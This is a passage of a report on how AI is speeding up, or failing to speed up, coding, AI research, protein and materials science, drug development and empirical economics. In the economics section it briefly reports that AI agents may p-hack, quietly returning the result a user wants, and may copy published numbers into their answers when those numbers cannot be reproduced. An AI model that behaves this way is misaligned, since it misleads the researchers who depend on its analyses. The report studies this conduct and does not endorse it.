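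The delay came in code review. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes. The bottleneck formula shows how this can cancel the gain. Suppose writing code is half the work on a finished feature, review and related work are the other half, and the 30% rise in code means writing became 1.3 times faster. The feature then takes 0.5/1.3 + 0.5 = 0.885 of its old time, a speed-up of about 13%, already close to Chen and Stratton's ceiling of 12%.

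However, reviewers now have 23% more pull requests to read for about the same number of finished features. If the second half of the work grows by 23%, the total becomes 0.385 + 0.615 = 1.00, and the gain disappears. If writing takes 70% of the work instead of half, the same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.10, still below the ceiling. Neither calculation includes the extra time each review took, which would lower both results further.

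A company can avoid this delay by reviewing less. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

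He and colleagues rule out a sudden drop in code quality but not a gradual decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are weak tests, since they would miss duplicated code, such as a one-hour limit copied into five files, or a security hole that nobody has found yet.

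Public AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the analysis weighted contributors equally. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who automate most, the review rate fell from about 50% to under 30%.

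### Faster AI development, on well-specified tasks

AI companies face the same bottlenecks when they use their models to build the next ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at one of these companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

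The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check some of METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

A well-specified task is self-contained and has a clear success criterion that a program can score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, such tasks leave out earlier conversations, familiarity with an existing body of code, cooperation with other people, and goals that no algorithm can score. In METR's follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when the scoring covered all of their work rather than only the automatic result. The doubling therefore measures progress on work that tests can check, and progress on other work may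 be slower.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which they said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Faster setup does not shorten the training run an experiment may have to wait for, and someone still has to choose which result to pursue.

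## Proteins and materials: predictions that need a laboratory

Biologists and materials scientists can settle few of their questions on a computer. To learn whether a protein binds its target, or whether a powder has the crystal structure a model predicted, somebody has to make it and measure it. AI has still changed both fields, most of all where past experiments had already produced many results.

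### Why protein structures suited AI

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene at little cost, but working out the shape of one protein in the laboratory could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, as Kohli explains in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026). Kohli runs the science programme at Google DeepMind, which built the prediction system AlphaFold. He thinks predicting protein shapes suited AI because the number of possible shapes was vast, the goal was easy to measure, and laboratories had spent decades producing examples to learn from.

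The examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 structures determined by experiment by 2020. The measurable goal came from CASP, a prediction contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures a laboratory has worked out but not yet published, so no team can look up the answers, and give the competing teams only the order of the amino acids.

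CASP's main score, the global distance test, lays the prediction over the structure measured in the laboratory and measures the share of amino acids that land within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a small atom. The score is the average of the four shares. If 60 of a protein's 100 amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80 within 2, 95 within 4 and all 100 within 8, the prediction scores (60 + 80 + 95 + 100)/4 = 83.75.

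The first AlphaFold led the field in 2018 but was not accurate enough to be useful to scientists. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4, and the organisers regarded scores above about 90 as comparable to laboratory results. Google DeepMind later released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all that scientists have catalogued. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

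In Wei's terms, the Protein Data Bank is an answer key prepared in advance. Biologists had spent about half a century determining its structures by experiment. AlphaFold learned from these structures directly, without the trial and error that coding models use, and its developers could score a prediction against a stored structure without running a new experiment. Few other fields have such an archive, so AlphaFold is a poor guide to how quickly AI will solve problems whose experiments have not yet been done.

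### What AlphaFold did for laboratories

In *AI in Science*, an Innovation Growth Lab study, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) looked for AlphaFold 2's effect in 5 million publications, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. They used citations to identify researchers who built on AlphaFold, and compared them with other structural biologists, including those who built on other leading methods of the same period.

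Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimentally determined structures than the comparison group, but their number of published papers rose by only 2.5%. For whole laboratories, papers rose by 5.1%, which was only marginally significant. Checked results in structural biology thus grew much faster than papers. Developers with coding agents had the opposite result, as their code multiplied while finished software barely grew.

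AlphaFold probably helps because a prediction also makes the experiment easier. To determine a protein's structure by X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of it, shine X-rays through the crystal and record a pattern of spots. To reconstruct the shape, they need both the brightness of the spots and the phase of each scattered wave, but the recording doesn't capture the phases. Researchers often estimate them from a similar protein whose structure they already know. When there is no such protein, a good prediction can take its place. In the bottleneck formula, AI then speeds up part of the checking as well as the guessing.

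The 45% figure is an uncertain estimate of AlphaFold's effect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers, but they note that well-funded or ambitious groups may have been quicker to adopt AlphaFold. They also counted anyone who cited it, which overstates how many people use it every day. The new structures were on average less like known ones and less sharply resolved, possibly because AlphaFold encourages people to try harder proteins. If so, the count understates the gain.

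The benefits are weaker further from the laboratory. Papers that cite AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to receive a citation from a clinical article, but the study found no significant increase in clinical citations for individual researchers or laboratories.

### Designing new proteins

Protein design is the reverse of structure prediction. The designer starts with a function, such as binding to a particular site on a receptor, and looks for an amino acid chain that would perform it. The Protein Data Bank has no structure to check a new protein against, so someone has to make the protein and test it.

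Laboratories have used specialised AI models to design proteins since the early 2020s. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models could do part of this work with reasoning and ordinary code. The first experiment involved minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a larger one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, lists the five targets, all human proteins: PD-L1, IL-7Rα, TrkA, VEGF-A and IL-17A. For IL-7Rα, a receptor involved in immune signalling, the model first proposed two ways the proteins could fit together. It then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the contact. Specialised biology models supplied the final sequences and chose which designs to test.

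OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for every target. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026), also gives the results of a second round, in which the models rewrote parts of antibodies that already worked. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes a similar minibinder campaign that Anthropic had run in August. Claude chose which specialised design models to install and operated them, and two outside laboratories measured the results.

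| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: new minibinders, five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| OpenAI: new binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| OpenAI: fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |
| Anthropic: new minibinders, 15 targets | 1,320 | 354 | 27% |

The two antibody tasks had higher success rates because the models began with proteins that already bound. The minibinder rates do not show which AI is the better designer, because the targets differed and Claude relied on specialised models for the design itself. The original 2023 paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, but comparisons with that figure need the same caution because only three of its five targets were also in OpenAI's test.

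At a success rate of 10.9%, researchers need about nine tests to find each binder. A laboratory can run hundreds of these tests side by side, so the failures cost money but add little waiting time. Laboratory tests are much slower than proof checkers, but researchers can still use AI to generate many guesses and test them.

Computed scores are a weaker guide than laboratory results. 凤凰网 reports that on MotifBench, which tests how well models design proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. No laboratory had made these proteins. In an account of its earlier work with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI wrote that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

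### Testing a drug in patients

Binding to a target is an early step in developing a drug. The molecule also has to reach the right tissue and avoid harming the patient. It then has to treat the disease, which can take years to observe.

Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has advanced further in development than any other drug from generative AI. The disease scars the lungs, and median survival after diagnosis is two to four years. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used one AI system to identify the protein TNIK as a cause of scarring and another to design a molecule that blocks it. Insilico reports that its projects take an average of 12 to 18 months to produce a candidate ready for animal safety studies, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. It makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project.

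The Phase 2a trial, an early test of safety and effect, gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The difference was encouraging but far from proof, because the groups averaged about 18 people and the trial mainly tested safety.

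The proof has to come from Phase 3. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in a trial that will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients, each treated for 52 weeks. A better model cannot shorten the 52 weeks, because the trial tests whether the drug slows a disease that develops over months and years. AI might help find suitable patients sooner or choose an earlier sign of benefit, but regulators would still need evidence from real patients that the early sign predicts the outcome they care about.

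By the bottleneck formula, AI has so far saved only a small part of the total time. The midpoints of Insilico's figures are 3.25 years for traditional early discovery and 1.25 years with AI. If animal studies, trials and approval take another nine years, the total falls from 12.25 years to 10.25, a speed-up of about 1.2. Even instant discovery would raise that only to about 1.4.

AI could help more by choosing better drugs. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so developers pay for roughly ten sets of trials per approved drug. If AI doubled the success rate to two in ten, the trial cost per approved drug would halve, even if each trial took as long as before. Nobody can measure the success rate of AI-designed drugs yet. Insilico has nominated 31 candidates for development, regulators have cleared 13 of them for human trials, and rentosertib is the company's first to reach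 Phase 3.

### AI co-scientists

Other systems propose hypotheses. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist uses a group of language-model agents to generate explanations for a scientific problem, then criticise, rank and revise them. DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes its best-known success. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist without revealing his unpublished answer. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, and the one it ranked first matched his answer. Both proposed that the bacteria's mobile DNA picks up tails from viruses and uses them to enter new species.

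*New Scientist* pointed out in 2025 that a 2023 paper by the same team, which the system had access to, already contained a large part of the answer. The system's work was therefore closer to combining published findings than to guessing without evidence, although combining findings is also much of what scientists do. The story was so striking because Penadés recognised the right answer at once, his laboratory having already done the experiments. A team without those years of work would have had five plausible explanations and no quick way to choose between them.

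Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. He chose two from his own reading, and Co-Scientist suggested three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked scarring and encouraged liver cells to regrow. Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist usually chooses better than an expert, and DeepMind selected the example. But cell tests can settle such comparisons, and a larger one would not be hard to run.

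DeepMind believes that agents have made ideas easy to generate while testing them remains slow and expensive, and that this gap is widening in most disciplines. Because DeepMind has an interest in selling the agents, it has no incentive to publicize this limit. Automated laboratories could narrow the gap, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a network of them. But they suit only some fields, and experiments on cells still have to wait for the cells to grow.

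### What GNoME means by a stable crystal

Materials scientists hoped for their own AlphaFold, and in November 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME, an AI system that predicts new crystals. Kohli reports that GNoME predicted 2.2 million new materials, including 380,000 predicted to be stable. Scientists previously knew of about 48,000 stable crystals, roughly 20,000 from experiments and 28,000 from earlier calculations.

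"Stable" here means only that a crystal's atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other crystals. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom, measured against the pure elements at 0. A model then proposes a new compound, A3B. The same atoms could instead form a mixture of pure A and AB, with half the atoms in each and an average energy of −0.5 per atom. If the calculated energy of A3B is −0.55, it is lower than the mixture's, and A3B counts as stable. If it is −0.45, a sample could in principle break down into A and AB.

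The stability of each newly predicted crystal also has to be compared with that of the others. GNoME predicted 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to previously known crystals, but only about 380,000 remained stable when its predictions were also compared with one another.

GNoME searched for stable crystals in repeated rounds. The system generated candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimated their energies. Researchers then checked the promising ones with density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation that takes much longer, and added the results to the network's training data. By the end, more than 80% of the structures the network picked were stable according to this calculation, compared with about 1% in earlier searches.

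The loop's fast, automatic check was itself a calculation, which treated the crystal as perfectly ordered and at absolute zero. It could not show whether anyone could make the crystal or whether the crystal would be useful. Some useful materials also fail the check, including diamond, which lasts even though it is slightly less stable than graphite at everyday pressure.

Some laboratory evidence supports GNoME. Other researchers had independently made 736 of its predicted crystals by the time the paper came out. But when the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024, they found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful at the same time. Many were close variants of known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Kohli compares GNoME's output to 800 years of scientific progress, but that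 figure counts predictions, and he writes that the best candidates still have to be synthesized and tested in a laboratory.

### The A-Lab dispute

A second paper, published on the same day as GNoME's, seemed to remove that obstacle. A team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had built the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. The team selected 58 compounds that calculations had predicted were stable and that it believed were new. The A-Lab worked on each one as follows.

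1. Software trained on published recipes proposed the starting powders and a furnace temperature.
2. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the result.
3. A machine shone X-rays at the sample. Every crystal scatters X-rays in its own pattern of peaks, and software compared the measured pattern with the one expected for the target.
4. If less than half of the sample was the target, the software changed the recipe and the robots tried again.

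After 17 days the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58. Chemists began to object within days, and in 2024 Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues published a full reply, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They went through every product and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Leeman and colleagues' most important objection was that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. A calculation may predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, alternating positions, but in a hot furnace the metals often spread at random over those positions. The random version may be an alloy that somebody described decades ago. The two versions produce almost the same X-ray pattern, though the ordered one adds some weak peaks. Leeman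 and colleagues also found that the software had matched many of the patterns badly.

Ceder replied that a person could analyse the patterns better but that the team had wanted to show what an automated laboratory can do. The robots did carry out dozens of syntheses without help. However, the software misinterpreted the measurements, and such errors are hard to notice when the same software decides whether the experiment has succeeded. Experienced chemists could find the errors because the team had published its X-ray patterns, but they needed far longer than the software did.

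### What laboratories have made since

Microsoft has turned AI-predicted materials into laboratory samples at least twice. In January 2024, the company and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery through which charged atoms move. Their software narrowed 32 million candidates to 18 in about 80 hours. Researchers made one that replaces some of the lithium with sodium and used it in a test battery that lit a bulb.

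A year later Microsoft published MatterGen, a model that designs crystals with requested properties. The team asked it for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory in Shenzhen made one of its suggestions, a tantalum–chromium oxide, and measured 169 gigapascals. The two metals shared the same positions in the sample's crystal structure. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the oxide was a compound known since 1972 and already in MatterGen's training data, the same kind of error that chemists had found in the A-Lab's results.

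A prototype battery and a stiff oxide are real, if modest, results. The computer search for the electrolyte took a few days, but making and testing it took months, and no one had yet asked whether a factory could produce it cheaply or whether it would survive thousands of charges.

### A study of acceleration that MIT disowned

In November 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* seemed to measure what materials scientists gain from AI. The paper, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a large American company that had given an AI design tool to its 1,018 researchers in a random order. Researchers with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. The paper also reported that the most able scientists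 gained most and that 82% of the staff enjoyed their work less.

Economists had lacked figures like these, which came from a randomised trial that followed work in a real laboratory from idea to product. Daron Acemoglu, who had just shared the Nobel Prize in economics, and his MIT colleague David Autor praised the paper in the press, and it became a standard reference in discussions of AI and science.

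In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who brought them to MIT. On 16 May MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be removed from the preprint server and withdrawn from consideration at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Toner-Rodgers had left the university by then. MIT did not publish its review's findings, citing student privacy.

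The paper had circulated for about six months. The company was anonymous and its data confidential, so readers could examine the statistical method but not whether the trial had taken place as described. By contrast, outside chemists could reanalyse the A-Lab's X-ray patterns within weeks, without permission from the people who had made the claim. Readers can rarely check a study of how a company's scientists work in this way, so they depend much more on trust. The 44% figure can no longer be used as evidence, and the speed-up in materials research remains largely unmeasured.

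### Between mathematics and the study of society

Proteins and materials lie between the two groups, with proteins closer to mathematics. Researchers could check predicted protein structures against known ones using a score that everyone accepted, and AI nearly solved the problem. Binding tests are slower, but they are cheap enough to run by the hundred. Materials scientists can quickly check only a material's calculated energy. The questions that matter to them, whether a crystal is new, can be made and does something useful, still take skilled people months to answer.

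The natural sciences and the study of society differ in more than how quickly results can be checked, since a Phase 3 trial takes as long as resolving many economic questions. Doctors can randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo, measure the same quantity in each and repeat the trial elsewhere, which economists can seldom do with a minimum wage. Slow experiments limit how much AI can speed up medicine, but most experts accept the answer when it comes.

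## Economics: papers written and checked by AI agents

Economists spend much of their time on work that a computer can check, such as cleaning data and running regressions, which estimate how one quantity changes with another. AI agents now do this work quickly and mostly correctly, and some produce complete papers. But economists usually want to know about causes, such as whether a subsidy raised employment, and a correct calculation doesn't settle that.

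### From a policy question to a finished paper

Governments adopt far more policies than economists have time to study. David Yanagizawa-Drott's Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich set up the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) to see whether AI agents could study more of them. APE generated 1,000 papers between January and April 2026. According to *Project APE*, a summary of its methods, Anthropic's Claude Code is the engine, and eleven models from seven providers rank ideas, review drafts and judge the results.

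1. The agent looks for a policy that took effect in some places but not others, or on a known date, and proposes questions about it. Other models rank the proposals.
2. It downloads real data, such as official statistics, surveys and government records, through public interfaces.
3. It writes and runs the analysis in R, a programming language for statistics.
4. It drafts the paper, with tables and references.
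5. Other models check the code and write reports in the style of journal referees, and the agent revises the paper.
6. The paper enters a tournament. A judge model, a language model that scores or ranks the work of others, compares two papers at a time without knowing which ones AI wrote. The project also swaps the order of the two papers, as *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) explains, so that a preference for whichever comes first cancels out.

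Some of the opponents are recent papers from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. According to *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), the judge is instructed to reward new questions, credible methods and openness about limitations, even when a paper finds that a policy had no effect. The lab releases everything, including its failures. It warns that nobody should base policy on the papers, according to a catalogue entry also titled *Project APE*.

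### The method behind most of the papers

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) found that difference-in-differences is the main method in 74% of APE's papers but only 24% of the published ones. The method can be used, for example, when one state starts to subsidise firms that hire young workers and a neighbouring state does not.

| Share of young adults in work | Before the subsidy | Three years later | Change |
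|---|---|---|---|
| State A (subsidy) | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| State B (no subsidy) | 62% | 65% | +3 points |

The subsidy's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 3 points. Subtracting B's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both states equally, such as a national recovery.

Anyone can check the subtraction, but the answer is right only if employment in A would also have risen by 3 points without the subsidy. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe it directly, because A did introduce the subsidy. If a car factory opened in A during those three years, some or all of the 3 points may be due to the factory.

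Difference-in-differences suits an automated pipeline because it needs only a policy's start date and public statistics for places with and without the policy, and the code is much the same each time. Li suspects that relying on it also limits the questions the agents study. Predicting how families would respond to a tax that no government has tried, for example, requires another method.

### Where the AI papers fell short

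Li compared 912 APE papers with 41 of the published papers, which had won 82.9% of their match-ups in the tournament. To find out why, Li scored ideas and execution separately. For ideas, a model summarized each paper's question and approach, but not its results, in a paragraph of 120 to 150 words. Two other models, trained on thousands of past publication decisions, then estimated how likely the idea was to belong in a top journal. For execution, the tournament's judge model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored each full paper from 1 to 5 on a six-part rubric.

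The published papers scored higher on both ideas and execution. The gap was 2.23 standard deviations for ideas, with an average probability of 47.1% against 16.5%, and 0.90 standard deviations for execution, with an average score of 4.38 against 3.84. Li attributes about 71% of the combined gap (2.23/3.13) to ideas.

A paper's rank in the tournament correlated more strongly with its execution score (0.40) than with its idea score (0.22), so this 71% does not explain the match-ups. The idea scores also partly measure prestige, because the models learned to judge ideas from which journals had accepted them, mostly in management research. All 41 human papers had already been accepted by a leading economics journal, so they are a much harder comparison than the average economics paper.

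On execution, AI papers did about as well as published papers in robustness checks, in which a researcher repeats an analysis with other reasonable choices to see whether the result holds. AI papers scored 3.91 and published papers 3.98, which is not a significant difference. The widest gap in execution, 3.32 against 4.20, was in explaining why a policy had its effect and whether the effect would hold elsewhere. Seven of the 912 AI papers beat the median published paper on both ideas and execution, and 585 beat the lowest published score on both.

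Models have improved since APE wrote these papers. For *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested models in November against the published work of a leading political scientist. They found that the newest models designed better studies than he had but mostly failed to pick better questions. Models may therefore have caught up in execution in less than a year, but they still have difficulty choosing questions.

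Agents also seem to do best on topics that many papers already cover. Zampa measured how crowded each paper's topic was by comparing its abstract with 1.67 million other economics abstracts published since 2000. The tournament gives each paper an Elo rating, like a chess player's, which goes up when it beats strong opponents. AI papers rated 45 Elo points higher for each standard deviation increase in crowding (confidence interval 7 to 83). On the usual Elo scale, 45 points raises the chance of beating an otherwise equal paper from 50% to about 56%. For published papers, the difference was 11 points and not statistically significant.

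With only 41 published papers, Zampa could not clearly establish that the two groups differ. The difference was significant on a second rating but not on Elo. The judge model may also rate familiar topics higher, which would produce the same pattern even if the two groups were equal in quality.

### Counting the errors

Checking 1,000 papers by hand would have cost the Zurich team too much, so it turned to AI verifiers and tested them first. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) classifies the errors a policy paper can contain and measures recall, the share of known errors that a verifier finds. The first reasoning models, in early 2025, found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99%. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about ninetyfold in a year.

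The 99% recall applies to papers with one known error. Recall fell when a paper contained several errors, and the verifiers' stated confidence was too unreliable to show when a person should check the paper.

*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes the results for the whole collection, which *The Economist* reported in November. The verifier found errors in all 1,000 papers, and 842 had at least one severe error, such as one that invalidated the main result. For comparison, the magazine worked with Refine, a company that checks research. Refine took 100 random papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026 and reviewed them with several AI models, and a person then looked for serious errors. Refine flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

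The two checks don't show that AI papers contain eight times as many serious errors as human ones, because they used different verifiers and different definitions of a serious error. Only Refine's check involved a person, who may have dismissed false alarms. Refine's papers had also passed journal review and been revised several times, while APE's were everything the pipeline had produced. A fairer test would run one verifier on both AI papers and ordinary human drafts, and have economists confirm a sample of the errors it found.

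Unless someone checks the errors that an AI reports, nobody knows how many are real. A widely shared post in November claimed that Claude had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that Durrett's astrophysicist colleague Paul Torrey looked at a few in papers he knew and quickly saw that they were not real errors. The first supposed error concerned a claim that simulations match observations, which Torrey considered generous but supported by evidence.

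Economics has had a similar audit, covering 138 papers from two economists known for their work on inequality. According to *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen 2026), two AI models examined each paper separately and a third agent tried to refute their objections. The agents reported 2,035 problems, 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number. The method as described doesn't include an economist confirming the problems, so they remain allegations.

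### Rerunning published studies

Economists often post a paper's data and code in a replication package. Anyone can then attempt a reproduction, which means rerunning the paper's analysis on the same data to see whether the numbers match. Reproduction is the part of social science most like software, because the check has a definite answer.

Coding agents are now good at reproducing published social science results. In SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark by Alizadeh et al., two agents received the replication materials of published studies, and the better one reproduced 93.4% of the tasks. Giving the agents the paper too improved their results slightly, but it also biased their answers on tasks that could not be reproduced from the materials. The right response to those tasks was to report failure, but an agent that can see the published number can repeat it without calculating it.

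*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) set agents a harder task. The agents had to write the analysis themselves from the data and a description of the method, without seeing the original code or results. According to Cowen's extract from *The Economist*, the AI and the original researchers were responsible for roughly equal shares of the mismatches with the original results across 48 papers. With better models, the researchers were responsible for a larger share, often presumably because their description did not quite match the method they had used.

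The largest exercise, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro's *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (2026), covers 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals. A language model reruns each study, compares the results with the published ones and tests how sensitive they are to the choices made. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, or 78%. In 496 articles it found a way to make a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy, and in 923 it produced a new extension of the analysis.

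A flagged discrepancy still needs checking, and it may be as small as a mistyped digit in an appendix. Checking all 3,460 flagged articles at half a day each would take one economist 1,730 working days, or nearly eight years. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, but the company did not endorse the results.

Running code also helps agents that are writing new analyses. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?*, cite a benchmark of econometric tasks on which agents got 79% right at first and 97% once they could run and revise their own code. The World Bank, where the three work, uses a coding test to hire research assistants, and agents scored 77% to 81% on it. The agents' code was complicated, though, and the reasons for their analytical choices were unclear, so a colleague would have trouble checking the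 work.

### Many analyses of one question

An analyst has to make dozens of choices that have no single right answer, such as which years to include. In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues published an experiment in which 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams' estimates ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive.

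AI agents seem to agree with one another more. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had agents independently analyse a question about immigration many times. The agents chose varied methods but reached consistent estimates. Their interpretations were less reliable because the researchers could steer them.

Serafin Grundl compared AI agents with human economists on the same causal tasks. According to the findings quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, the median estimates were generally similar, but the human estimates had more extreme values. Grundl then had three AI models rank 300 sets of submissions, each with one human entry and three from AI. All three models ranked the human researchers last on average.

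APE's judge model, by contrast, strongly preferred the human papers. This is most likely because APE's human entries were polished articles from leading journals, while Grundl's were code and short write-ups from an exercise. AI reviewers may also favour the way AI systems write, and a ranking by other AI reviewers cannot rule that out.

Consistent estimates suggest that an agent will rarely make a very large mistake, but they are weaker evidence that its answer is right. If twenty copies of a model all choose the same neighbouring state for comparison, their agreement reflects a single shared choice. The spread among human teams' estimates at least showed readers that the data did not settle the question.

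Agents also make it easy to search for a desired answer. Suppose a subsidy has no effect, and a researcher tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Reporting only the significant results is called p-hacking. In January, Pepinsky (2026) warned in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* that an agent might do this without its user's knowledge, returning the result it infers the user wants. Alizadeh et al. later showed that subtle changes in a prompt's wording could push agents towards searching for a confirming result.

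### What a correct calculation leaves open

Rainey (2026), in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, says a good analysis needs both reasonable decisions by the researcher and code that carries them out. A typical political science project has 500 to 2,500 lines of code, and agents help greatly in getting them right. In the subsidy example, the code may carry out the researcher's decisions perfectly and still compare A with the wrong state.

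Economists test the parallel trends assumption, usually by checking whether employment in the two states moved together before the subsidy. The test can easily miss a difference in trends. Suppose employment had been rising 0.8 points a year faster in A than in B, with a standard error of 0.5. A difference normally counts as significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error, so this one would not. Yet over three years the same drift would add up to 2.4 points, most of the 3 points credited to the subsidy.

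Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott say an automated verifier should be able to check, for example, whether a paper's analysis used the stated data and whether its estimate and p-value are right. The files contain the answers to these questions, but they don't show what would have happened in state A without the subsidy. Economists argue about that by looking for rival explanations, trying other comparison states and checking whether the effect appears where theory predicts it.

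An agent could do parts of this work in an afternoon, such as searching local newspapers for the car factory or running the comparison against every other state. Li's scores suggest that agents already do robustness checks as thoroughly as published authors. Better data can also remove the need for the assumption. If a state has too little money for every applicant and picks firms by lottery, the losing firms show what would have happened to the winners without the money. A verifier can then check nearly everything that matters, as in a drug trial. But most governments do not use a lottery to decide which places get a law.

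Even a correct estimate for one state may not apply to another. Testing whether it does requires a replication, in which researchers repeat the study with new data. Agents that rerun old files cannot do this. The SCORE project examined 3,900 social science papers with the help of 865 researchers. Saunders recounts in *Half the Building Is Still Standing* that only about half of the studies they tried to replicate held up.

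### Economic theory

Some economists write down assumptions about how people and firms behave and prove theorems from them, instead of working with data. Their work resembles mathematics, so one might expect AI to help them more than it helps economists who work with data.

Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University tested how well AI finds flaws in economic theory papers. According to Cowen's extract from *The Economist*, the conclusion was that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but does not reliably replace the judgment needed to find one. For example, a paper might assume that a firm picks the most profitable price. If the firm can charge anything below 10 but not 10 itself, and profit keeps rising with price, there is no best price, because a price closer to 10 always earns more. A model asked whether a best price exists would answer at once, but it is harder to notice while reading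 the proof that it depends on one.

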